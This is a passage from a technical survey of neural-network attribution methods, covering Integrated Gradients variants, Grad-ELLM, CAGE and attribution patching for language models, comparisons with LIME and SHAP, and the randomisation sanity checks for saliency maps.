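| DIG | 0.310 → 0.384 | 0.249 → 0.263 | 0.292 → 0.287 |
| SIG | 0.466 → 0.473 | 0.398 → 0.440 | 0.393 → 0.392 |

With padding as the baseline, DIG beat Integrated Gradients on this measure in all nine combinations of model and data set, but with the mask as the baseline it lost in all nine. Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space matters less than Sanyal and Ren thought, and the reversal suggests that DIG mostly made up for a poor baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) still builds on DIG. It places evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for a word near each one.

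SIG has the highest scores in the table, but it hardly needs gradients. By completeness, a word's entries add up to $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$ before rescaling, which is the drop in the score when the mask replaces that word. One extra forward pass per word gives this drop exactly. Enguehard states the equation but computes the integral with 50 gradients per word. Comprehensiveness also measures the effect of removing words, so SIG's good results are not surprising.

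SIG shares the main weakness of removing one word at a time, which is that it can miss words whose effects overlap. Suppose two words each add 1 to a score that is capped at 1. Masking either word alone leaves the score at 1, so SIG gives both words zero. Integrated Gradients gives each of them 0.5.

### Attributing generated text

A language model generates one token at a time, so attributions can be computed for each token it generates. The target score is the logit or probability of the next token, and the features are all the tokens before it. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network's translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. Most of the attribution for "und" went to "and", and most of the attribution for "Morgen" went to "morning".

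The amount of computation grows with the length of the answer. For a 500-token answer, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 25,000 forward and backward passes. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the result is a table of about 625,000 scores, because each generated token has a score for every token before it.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, which classified film reviews with one word each. The plain gradient took 0.63 seconds per review, and Integrated Gradients took 6.45 seconds with only 16 steps. At that rate, applying Integrated Gradients to every token of a 500-token answer would take almost an hour. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal representation at a time, took 45 seconds per review.

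### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan propose a faster method, *Grad-ELLM*, which took 0.32 seconds. It resembles Grad-CAM, with the value vectors of attention in place of an image network's feature maps. Let $l_t$ be the logit of the next token, $o_c$ entry $c$ of the attention output at the last position, and $v_{ic}$ entry $c$ of the value vector of token $i$. In one layer, token $i$ then receives

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial l_t}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big).$$

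The sum estimates how much the token's value vector raises the logit, and $\lambda_i$ stands for how much attention the token gets. Grad-ELLM adds up the results over several layers and rescales them.

Huang and Chan compute the factor $\lambda_i$ by rescaling the similarities behind the attention weights to run from 0 to 1. They found the model's own softmax weights too concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose three tokens have similarities of 10, 8 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0, whereas Grad-ELLM uses 1, 0.8 and 0. The second token gets almost as much credit as the first, although the model gave it less than a seventh as much weight. The rescaling spreads the attribution over more of the text, but it departs from the model's actual calculation.

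### A test with equal amounts of text

Huang and Chan also found a flaw in two existing faithfulness tests, *Soft-NS* and *Soft-NC*. Both treat a token's score, scaled to between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with that probability, otherwise sets it to zero, and measures how little the model's next-token probabilities change. Soft-NC removes each embedding with that probability and measures how much the next-token probabilities change.

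In the Soft-NS test, a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while Integrated Gradients kept only 18. Random scores then got the better Soft-NS result, 0.132 compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients.

The corrected tests raise all scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the new scores average a set value $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With $\alpha = 1/2$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53, and the ranking stays the same. Every method therefore keeps or removes the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan ran the tests for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, drew 15 random samples for each, and reported the area under the resulting curve. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification and two text-generation data sets.

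Grad-ELLM had the highest average on the removal test for both models, but this is weak evidence that it is the best method. On one model it averaged 0.919 and DeepLIFT 0.887. Most of Grad-ELLM's average comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which scores exceeded 2. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55, behind Value Zeroing at 0.57. On the other model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.520 and DeepLIFT 0.517, while Integrated Gradients averaged 0.499, the same as random scores. No method was clearly best on the test that keeps tokens.

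The set-up also favoured Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each model and data set using the same two tests, and they ran Integrated Gradients with only 16 steps, which is often too few. They also report that the attribution methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. The correction to the tests therefore seems more solid than the new method.

### Influence through earlier generated tokens

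Scoring each generated token separately misses much of the prompt's influence on a long answer. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 apples, buys 4 and eats 2, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then "7 − 2 = 5". When we explain the "5", the "7" is already part of the input, so we compute the gradients for the "3" and the "4" with the "7" held fixed. The "3" and the "4" may therefore get almost no direct credit for the "5", even though they helped to determine it through the "7".

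Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect effects with a method called CAGE:

1. Attribute every generated token to all the tokens before it, using any method for single predictions. Integrated Gradients would do, as would AttnLRP.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each token's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. Write the results as a matrix $A$ in which $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$ that comes from token $j$.
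3. Add up the influence along all routes, direct and indirect:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

4. Add the rows of $Y$ for the tokens to be explained, and report the entries for the prompt.

In the example, suppose the "7" depends equally on "3" and "4", while the "5" depends 60% on the "7" and 40% on "2". The direct scores for the prompt are then 0 for "3", 0 for "4" and 0.4 for "2". CAGE splits the "7"'s 60% equally between "3" and "4", so the scores become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

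Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct scores, using five underlying attribution methods. They scored whole sentences to save time and ran deletion tests that replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens. They used 500 examples each from MorehopQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, and Facts, in which the model repeats some of the statements in its prompt. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, which covered the five methods, both data sets, two 8-billion-parameter models (a Llama and a Qwen), and two versions of the test.

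The gains vary a lot in size. For Integrated Gradients on MorehopQA with Llama, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) fell from 0.474 to 0.412. In the closest comparison, it fell from 0.185 to 0.184. The 40 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same models and examples, but the consistent improvement is still good evidence that indirect influence matters.

The choice of underlying method often mattered more than the graph. On MorehopQA with Llama, removing sentences and measuring the effect scored 0.341 without CAGE, much better than Integrated Gradients with CAGE. However, the test removes sentences in the same way, which favours that method.

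Walker and Ewetz used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences and measured what fraction of the relevant sentences got roughly equal shares of the attribution. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. This measure assumes that every relevant sentence matters about equally. CAGE also passes influence along many routes, which may even out the shares regardless of how the model reached its answer.

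CAGE also leaves out anything in the prompt that made a generated token less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend this because negative scores can flip sign and cancel as they pass through the graph. They describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's computation. They also say that results were consistently worse without the rescaling to 1. But in their test on a Qwen model, one of the two underlying methods did slightly better without it, scoring 0.346 compared with 0.351 (lower is better).

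### Attribution inside the network

CAGE treats generated tokens as intermediate steps. A network also has intermediate steps within a single forward pass, and gradients can score those too. *Conductance*, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2018, divides the Integrated Gradients total among hidden units. As the input moves along the straight line from baseline to input, a unit with value $h$ receives

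$$\mathrm{Cond}_h = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\, \frac{dh}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturation function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the hidden unit is $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and the score is $1 - h$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $h$ falls from 1 to 0. This raises the score from 0 to 1, so the conductance of $h$ is 1, the whole change in the score. *Layer conductance* computes this value for every unit in a layer. The values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ as long as no signal bypasses the layer.

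Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about Integrated Gradients, instead draws the straight line through one layer's activations and attributes a later layer's activations to them. The post argues that attributions should remain sensible when the activations are rotated, because hidden layers have no natural axes, and that only the straight line ensures this. This argument relies on the 2017 claim about path methods that Lundstrom and colleagues refuted, so it needs the extra assumption they introduced.

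Apollo Research could not find a principled baseline for activations. A zero baseline in one layer doesn't always produce zeros in the next, since a sigmoid, for example, turns 0 into 0.5. Average activations have a similar problem, because the average of a layer's outputs usually differs from its output for the average input. In a reply to Apollo's post, a reader questions whether completeness is worth having and sees no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline.

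### Attribution patching

Researchers who look for a *circuit*, the set of components responsible for some behaviour, can avoid an artificial baseline by comparing two real texts. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and the second, *corrupted* text is "Rome is the capital of". *Activation patching* runs the model on the first text but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second, then measures the change in the log-probability of "France". This measures the component's effect directly, but it takes one forward pass per component, so testing 30,000 connections would take 30,000 passes.

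*Attribution patching* estimates all these changes with two forward passes and one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula for a component with activation $a$, original text $x$, corrupted text $x'$ and log-probability $L$ of the correct answer:

$$\hat{e} = \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)^\top\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a}.$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion behind gradient × input, with the corrupted activation as the baseline. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies the expansion to the connections between components, multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

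Like gradient × input, the estimate fails under saturation. If $L$ is the saturation function and the swap takes $a$ from 2 to 0, the true effect is −1 but the estimate is 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) therefore introduced *EAP-IG*, which averages the gradient over blends of the two texts. With $z$ and $z'$ for the embeddings of the original and corrupted text,

$$\hat{e}^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a}.$$

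If $a$ moves evenly from 0 to 2 in the example, the estimate is −1, as it should be.

Researchers often want to know how far a swap moves the model's whole output distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output. Plain attribution patching gives every connection a score of 0 on this measure, because the divergence is at its minimum for the original text and its gradient there is therefore zero. Averaging avoids this problem by using gradients at the blended texts, where they are generally not zero.

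EAP-IG is still an estimate, because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in $a$ instead of multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in $a$ at that step. Suppose the blend moves from the corrupted text at $\alpha = 0$ to the original at $\alpha = 1$, with $a = \alpha^2$ and $L = a^2$. Swapping in the corrupted activation changes $L$ by −1. Plain attribution patching estimates −2, and EAP-IG estimates about −0.67. A variant that blends the activations themselves gives exactly −1, but it has to repeat the calculation for each layer.

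*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, compares the two variants on 11 pairs of model and task. It scores how well the chosen circuits perform the task relative to the full model. Blending the inputs did better in nine pairs, tied in one and lost in one. This may be because blended inputs keep the network's activations consistent with each other, while blending one layer's activations can produce a set of activations that no input would cause. In one pair, blending the inputs scored 3.20 and blending the activations scored 2.07. A score of 3.20 means that the circuits outperformed the full model, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit reproduces what the model does.

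EAP-IG is now in regular use. For example, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies it to find the connections that lead language models to overstate their confidence in their answers. But as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, every version needs a corrupted text that lines up with the original. It is easy to swap "Paris" for "Rome" in a short sentence, while a long, free-form answer may have no obvious counterpart.

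## Why use gradients rather than LIME or SHAP on images and text?

LIME and KernelSHAP, the best-known *model-agnostic* methods, need no gradients. They run the model on many altered copies of the input and measure how the output changes. This works for any model, but photographs and long texts have so many features that the number of runs needed becomes a problem.

### Masking, querying and fitting a linear model

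Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For a photograph it takes these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many masked copies, each with a random selection of superpixels painted grey. A list $z$ describes each copy, with $z_i = 1$ if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey.
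3. Run the model on every copy and record the target score.
4. Give each copy the weight $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is its distance from the original photograph, so that nearly intact copies count most.
5. Fit a linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the weighted scores, using at most $K$ superpixels. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions.

For text, the features are words, and the masked copies leave some of them out.

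KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, fits the same kind of linear model without the limit of $K$ features. If $|z|$ of the $M$ features are visible, the copy's weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\, |z|\, (M-|z|)}.$$

With four features, a copy has weight 1/4 if one or three of them are visible and 1/8 if two are. The fully masked copy and the intact input have infinite weight, so the linear model must match the score at both, which guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the linear model's coefficients are the Shapley values.

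LIME's attributions depend on its weights, which the user has to set by choosing a kernel width. Suppose a photograph has two regions and the score is 1 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. KernelSHAP gives each region 1/2. If LIME's weights are 1 for the intact photograph, 1/2 with one region masked and 1/4 with both masked, it gives each region 2/3, for a total of 4/3. A narrower kernel would push each attribution towards 1, the drop in score from masking that region alone.

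### Counting the passes

The table compares the work needed to explain one prediction for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 input values. It assumes 50 superpixels for methods that use them.

| Method | Features | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 150,528 values | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 150,528 values | 50 | 50 |
| One Shapley ordering | 150,528 values | 150,529 | 0 |
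| One Shapley ordering | 50 superpixels | 51 | 0 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 50 superpixels | 5,000 | 0 |

A feature's Shapley value is an average over orderings of the features. Sampling just one ordering means starting from the baseline, restoring the features one at a time, and querying the model after each. Stanford's *Explanations* (2021), a set of course slides, calls good approximations infeasible for networks with a huge number of features.

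KernelSHAP's regression needs at least 150,528 queries to fit 150,528 coefficients, and the usual least-squares calculation uses a matrix with about 23 billion entries.

But the table also shows that the largest gap comes from scoring every colour value. With 50 superpixels, one ordering takes about as many forward passes as Integrated Gradients, and 100 orderings take about 5,000, which is tens of times more work than Integrated Gradients instead of thousands.

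The settings in the table are common. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses 5,000 samples for LIME, 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, and 100 background examples for KernelSHAP. The background examples supply values for the masked features. If the program averages the score over all of them, each mask takes 100 queries.

### Why the backward pass is cheap

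In a layer that turns 1,000 values into 500, the forward pass multiplies each input by 500 weights, for a total of 500,000 multiplications. The backward pass turns 500 rates of change into 1,000, using each of the same 500,000 weights once, so it takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Training needs another 500,000 multiplications to get the gradient for the weights, but attribution doesn't need that gradient.

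Computing the score and its gradient takes about as much computation as two or three forward passes, regardless of the number of input features. This procedure, *reverse-mode differentiation*, is efficient because it starts from a single number, the target score. Estimating the gradient by nudging each input value separately would take 150,528 extra forward passes for a 224 × 224 RGB image.

However, the backward pass needs more memory. It uses values from the forward pass, such as which ReLUs were active, so the program must keep them for every layer. A program that only queries the model can discard a layer's values once no later layer needs them. A layer with 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 positions holds about 3.2 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Fifty such layers would take 160 megabytes per image, or 8 gigabytes for a batch of 50 images. Programs can reduce this by storing the values for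 only some layers and recomputing the others, which takes roughly one more forward pass.

Starting from a single number is also a limitation, because each additional target score needs another backward pass. A masked query returns the scores of all classes, so LIME can explain every class with the same 5,000 queries. The difference is greater for generated text. If the answer is fixed, one forward pass on a masked prompt gives the new probability of every answer token. For a 500-token answer, 1,000 masks therefore take 1,000 forward passes, while Integrated Gradients takes 25,000 forward and backward passes. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) places Integrated Gradients, applied to a layer of a language model, between LIME and SHAP in the compute it needs.

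### Sampling noise, and how LIME relates to SmoothGrad

LIME's masks are random, so two runs on the same photograph can give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weights made the method fairly robust to this randomness. Integrated Gradients gives the same result every time if the baseline and steps stay the same. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) reports stable attributions from Integrated Gradients for a sentiment classifier and noticeably variable ones from KernelSHAP, but gives no scores for the comparison.

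Repeatable attributions aren't necessarily accurate. With too few steps, Integrated Gradients returns the same wrong numbers each time, while with LIME the user can at least see from the variation between runs that the results may be unreliable. Some gradient methods are random too, including SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients.

LIME and SmoothGrad are in fact closely related. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* studies *C-LIME*, a version of LIME for continuous features. Instead of masking, it adds Gaussian noise to the input $x$ and fits a linear model to the scores of the noisy copies. With enough samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad both give feature $i$ the attribution

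$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I).$$

This is the slope of the least-squares fit, which equals the average gradient by Stein's lemma. For example, both methods give 2 for $f(a) = a^2$ at $x = 1$, whatever the noise level.

The result requires both methods to use the same Gaussian noise, every copy to have equal weight, and the linear model to include all features without a complexity penalty. Ordinary LIME on photographs masks whole superpixels, weights the copies unequally and keeps only $K$ features, so its heatmap need not match SmoothGrad's.

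The theorem also needs a condition on the model. The paper states it for any function, but a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$ is a counterexample. Its derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so SmoothGrad gives 0, whereas C-LIME fits a line with a slope of about $0.4/\sigma$. Gradient methods therefore miss the jumps in a model made of steps, while LIME still detects them.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME differ in how many samples they need. The number that the paper proves sufficient grows with $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad and with $d \ln d$ for C-LIME, where $d$ is the number of features. A backward pass returns $d$ derivatives, whereas a query returns one score, so C-LIME needs at least $d$ queries to determine $d$ slopes. The two methods agreed after about 100 samples in the paper's experiments, but the experiments used small networks with 2, 11 and 15 features.

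### Pixels or superpixels?

LIME gives each superpixel a single score, so an eye and the fur around it share a score if they fall into the same superpixel. Gradient methods score every pixel. Users can also sum Integrated Gradients attributions over any regions and the totals still satisfy completeness, whereas LIME gives them no way to divide a superpixel's score among its pixels.

Finer scores help only if the detail reflects what the network uses, and the graininess of many gradient maps gives reason to doubt that it does. Finer scores also don't solve a problem that Ribeiro and colleagues identify with superpixels. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels explains the label, because the tint covers the whole picture, and a heatmap of individual pixels can't express this either.

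*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. The table shows each method's average time over the networks, and its hit rate and instability for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, in that order. The hit rate is the share of photographs in which the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the object. Choosing a pixel at random would give a hit rate of about 0.61. Instability measures how much the heatmap changes when the photograph changes slightly. Occlusion slides a mask across the photograph, and RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the network's score for the masked photograph.

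| Method | Time (ms) | Hit rate (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 32 | 0.82, 0.65 | 0.77, 2.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 27 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.27, 1.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 480 | 0.92, 0.64 | 0.89, 1.11 |
| RISE | 670 | 0.82, 0.73 | 0.33, 0.19 |
| LIME | 1,488 | 0.94, 0.87 | 1.31, 1.68 |
| Occlusion | 11,011 | 0.95, 0.76 | 0.94, 1.00 |

LIME had a higher hit rate than Integrated Gradients on five networks, tied on two and did worse on one. On ViT-B/16, the top pixel of Integrated Gradients was hardly more likely to lie in the box than a random pixel. The test favours methods that score larger areas, because a single noisy pixel can decide the result. It also does not measure faithfulness, since the network may rely on the background. Still, these results are a reason not to read much into the top pixel.

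Integrated Gradients was more stable than LIME on seven of the eight networks. However, RISE, which uses random masks, was more stable than both on all eight, so random masks don't necessarily make a method unstable. RISE's heatmaps were nearly uniform, which helps explain why they changed so little.

The benchmark gives no clear reason to prefer Integrated Gradients or LIME for faithfulness. On one measure, the methods compared did not differ significantly ($p = 0.57$). On another, Integrated Gradients beat LIME on five of eight networks, but the differences between methods were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Grad-CAM was much faster than both and usually located the object better, but it failed on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a different form of attention. Its hit rate there was 0.55.

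LIME took only three times as long as Integrated Gradients here, a much smaller gap than expected from the number of passes in the earlier table. The timings are rough: SmoothGrad should compute the gradient many times, yet at 21 milliseconds it appears faster than a single gradient. The ratio also depends on the number of samples and steps, and varies widely between studies. In *DeepFaith* (2025), LIME was slower in five of six image tests, by at most a factor of 2.8. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports 28.6 seconds for LIME on satellite and aerial images, compared with 0.26 for DeepLIFT and 0.12 for Grad-CAM.

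### Masked inputs, and why text is different

Another argument for gradients is that Integrated Gradients seems to disrupt the image less than LIME does. LIME keeps a random number of superpixels and greys out the rest, so on average half the photograph is grey. Integrated Gradients runs the network on darkened copies of the photograph, which keep every edge in place. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to images that combine parts of the input with parts of the baseline, as LIME's do, but only speculated that they distort the attributions.

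The dimmed images along the path can still be off-distribution, since few training photographs have 2% of normal brightness. The tests with a small bump beside the path showed that the network's response to such images can affect the heatmap. Only the plain gradient uses the real photograph alone, and it suffers from saturation.

For text, the argument favours model-agnostic methods. A text with some words masked or removed may be ungrammatical, but it still consists of tokens the model knows. The straight path between two embeddings mostly passes through points that match no token.

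This may be one reason why gradients have a weaker lead on text. *Noiser* (2025) tests ten attribution methods on six language models. On LongRA, one of its data sets, eight of the methods have identical scores for two Gemma models of different sizes, which suggests a copying error, so the following averages leave out both models (higher is better).

| Method | Average faithfulness over four models |
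|---|---|
| Noiser, the paper's own method | 4.99 |
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 2.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.73 |
| Gradient × input | 2.31 |
| SHAP | 1.87 |
| LIME | 0.80 |

Integrated Gradients clearly beats SHAP and LIME, but so does removing one token at a time, which takes only one query per token.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides models with controlled behaviour, so the correct attributions are known. One is a language model that responds to trigger words. On a measure of how much attribution falls on the trigger, removing features one at a time scored 1.00, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. A single trigger is an ideal case for removal, which would do worse if several words supported the same output, but 0.04 is still a poor score on a task with such an obvious answer.

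The speed advantage can disappear on text as well. In Huang and Chan's timings, ReAGent, a method that repeatedly replaces tokens, took 17.5 seconds per film review. Integrated Gradients was faster with 16 steps, but with 50 it would take about 20 seconds. The plain gradient is still much faster to compute.

### Where model-agnostic methods are better or the only choice

Many of the strongest language models are available only through an interface that returns text or probabilities, so users can't compute gradients. If it returns probabilities, they can mask parts of the prompt and fit a linear model, as LIME does. If it returns only text, they need another way to score the response. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a second model to judge how well prompts and responses fit together,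 then use it to train an interpreter that picks out influential prompt sentences without further queries. These explanations take little compute, but they reflect the second model, which may have learned the wrong connections.

Gradients also fail when part of a system is not differentiable. Suppose a search engine selects documents and a language model answers from them. A small change to the question either leaves the selection unchanged or swaps one document for another, so no useful gradient passes through the search step. Masking words in the question and rerunning the whole system still works.

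Decision trees have the same problem. Their output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For these models, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values quickly, and Covert and Lee note that it is built into the popular libraries XGBoost and LightGBM.

The choice is less clear for neural networks on tabular data, which have gradients but often few features. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which uses network traffic records, SHAP scored 0.63 for faithfulness on neural networks, Integrated Gradients 0.57 and LIME 0.28. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), Integrated Gradients outperformed SHAP on patient records. LIME, with only 200 samples, did not beat Integrated Gradients in any of nine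 combinations of model and task.

Model-agnostic methods are often better for text when the user wants to score a few large parts. *llmSHAP* (2025) treats each symptom in a patient description as one feature and uses 4 to 10 of them. Ten symptoms have 1,024 combinations, which is few enough to query them all and calculate exact Shapley values. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) explains answers generated from retrieved documents. Five documents have only 32 combinations. In the paper's tests, LIME and several Shapley-based methods were about equally faithful.

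The Integrated Gradients attributions of a phrase's tokens do not add up to the effect of removing the phrase. If the score behaves like $x_1 x_2$, where each variable is 1 when its phrase is present and 0 when it is removed, the two phrases can get 1/2 each, although removing either one lowers the score by 1. Deleting the phrase and running the model once more measures the effect directly.

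## Does the attribution change when the model's behaviour does, and only then?

A method's speed and hit rate don't show whether its heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. An edge detector outlines every object in a photograph without using a network, and its output looks much like some heatmaps. If an attribution explains a network's behaviour, it should change when that behaviour changes and stay the same when it doesn't. Researchers test the first requirement by altering the network while keeping the same photograph, and the second by altering the photograph too slightly to change the prediction.

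### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made the comparison with edge detectors and proposed two tests. The *model randomisation test* replaces trained weights with random ones. Its main version starts at the output:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Give the top layer new random weights and compute the heatmap again.
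3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained.

The *data randomisation test* shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network can do this only by memorising them, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

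Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels. They calculated it once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they also compared edge directions and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all these measures were within 0.005 of zero.

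The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the model randomisation test because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. For a network that estimated a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map with trained weights as with entirely random ones, so a radiologist could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

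Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The rank correlation between their signed attributions and the original ones fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks. Digits were also still visible in the attributions for a model trained on shuffled labels.

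A network's architecture can produce outlines in a gradient map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter followed by ReLUs and sums the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units among the nine around it. In an even area these units are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge some are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs there even if the weights are random.

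### Why Integrated Gradients keeps the outline

Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, a factor that is the same for every network. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, and the baseline is black. The average gradients are $(3, -1, 2, -1)$ in the trained network and $(-2, 4, -1, 2)$ in a random one.

| Network | Attributions | Absolute values |
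|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0, 0, 0.4, −1 | 0, 0, 0.4, 1 |
| Random | 0, 0, −0.2, 2 | 0, 0, 0.2, 2 |

The absolute values rank the pixels identically, for a correlation of 1. With the signs included, the correlation is −1.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already made this point in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier workshop version of the study, Adebayo and colleagues' *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline they get zero attribution for every network. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Even two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in both.

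Sundararajan and Taly compared attribution maps from before and after they randomised the output layer. When they counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell to about 0.4. It fell no further because pixel brightness still scaled both maps. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gave maps with almost the same correlation, 0.424. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation for the whole image fell to zero.

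The reply shows convincingly that Integrated Gradients responds to the weights, at least on MNIST. Heatmaps of absolute values can still mislead people, though, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that such heatmaps lose relevant information. They recommend separate channels for positive and negative attributions. The random network also no longer gave the original label a high score, so the attributions summed to nearly zero. Rescaling hid this warning sign because each heatmap still filled the full range of brightness.

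In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of leaving out the multiplication by the difference between input and baseline. On an Inception network, maps of the average gradient alone looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of full Integrated Gradients. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare the two versions. The version without the multiplication is only a diagnostic, because its values no longer add up to the change in the score.

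The outline is mainly a problem for images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also randomised a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews, and both versions of the attributions changed as soon as they randomised the top layer, with a median similarity to the original attributions close to zero. Embeddings have no visible outline to preserve, and adding up the entries for each token lets positive and negative values cancel. But these averages come from only ten examples.

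Some of the change in such tests may be numerical error. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured *infidelity*, a generalisation of the completeness check where lower values are better. For Integrated Gradients on the Inception network, it rose from 2.8 to 12.7 million after they randomised the top few blocks. They suspect that random weights make the gradients noisier and the integral harder to approximate. If so, a new heatmap can differ from the original partly because it was computed with too few steps.

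### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can also fail a sanity check because of the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST picture contains nothing but a digit. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond mostly to the digit too, so similar maps are not evidence against the method.

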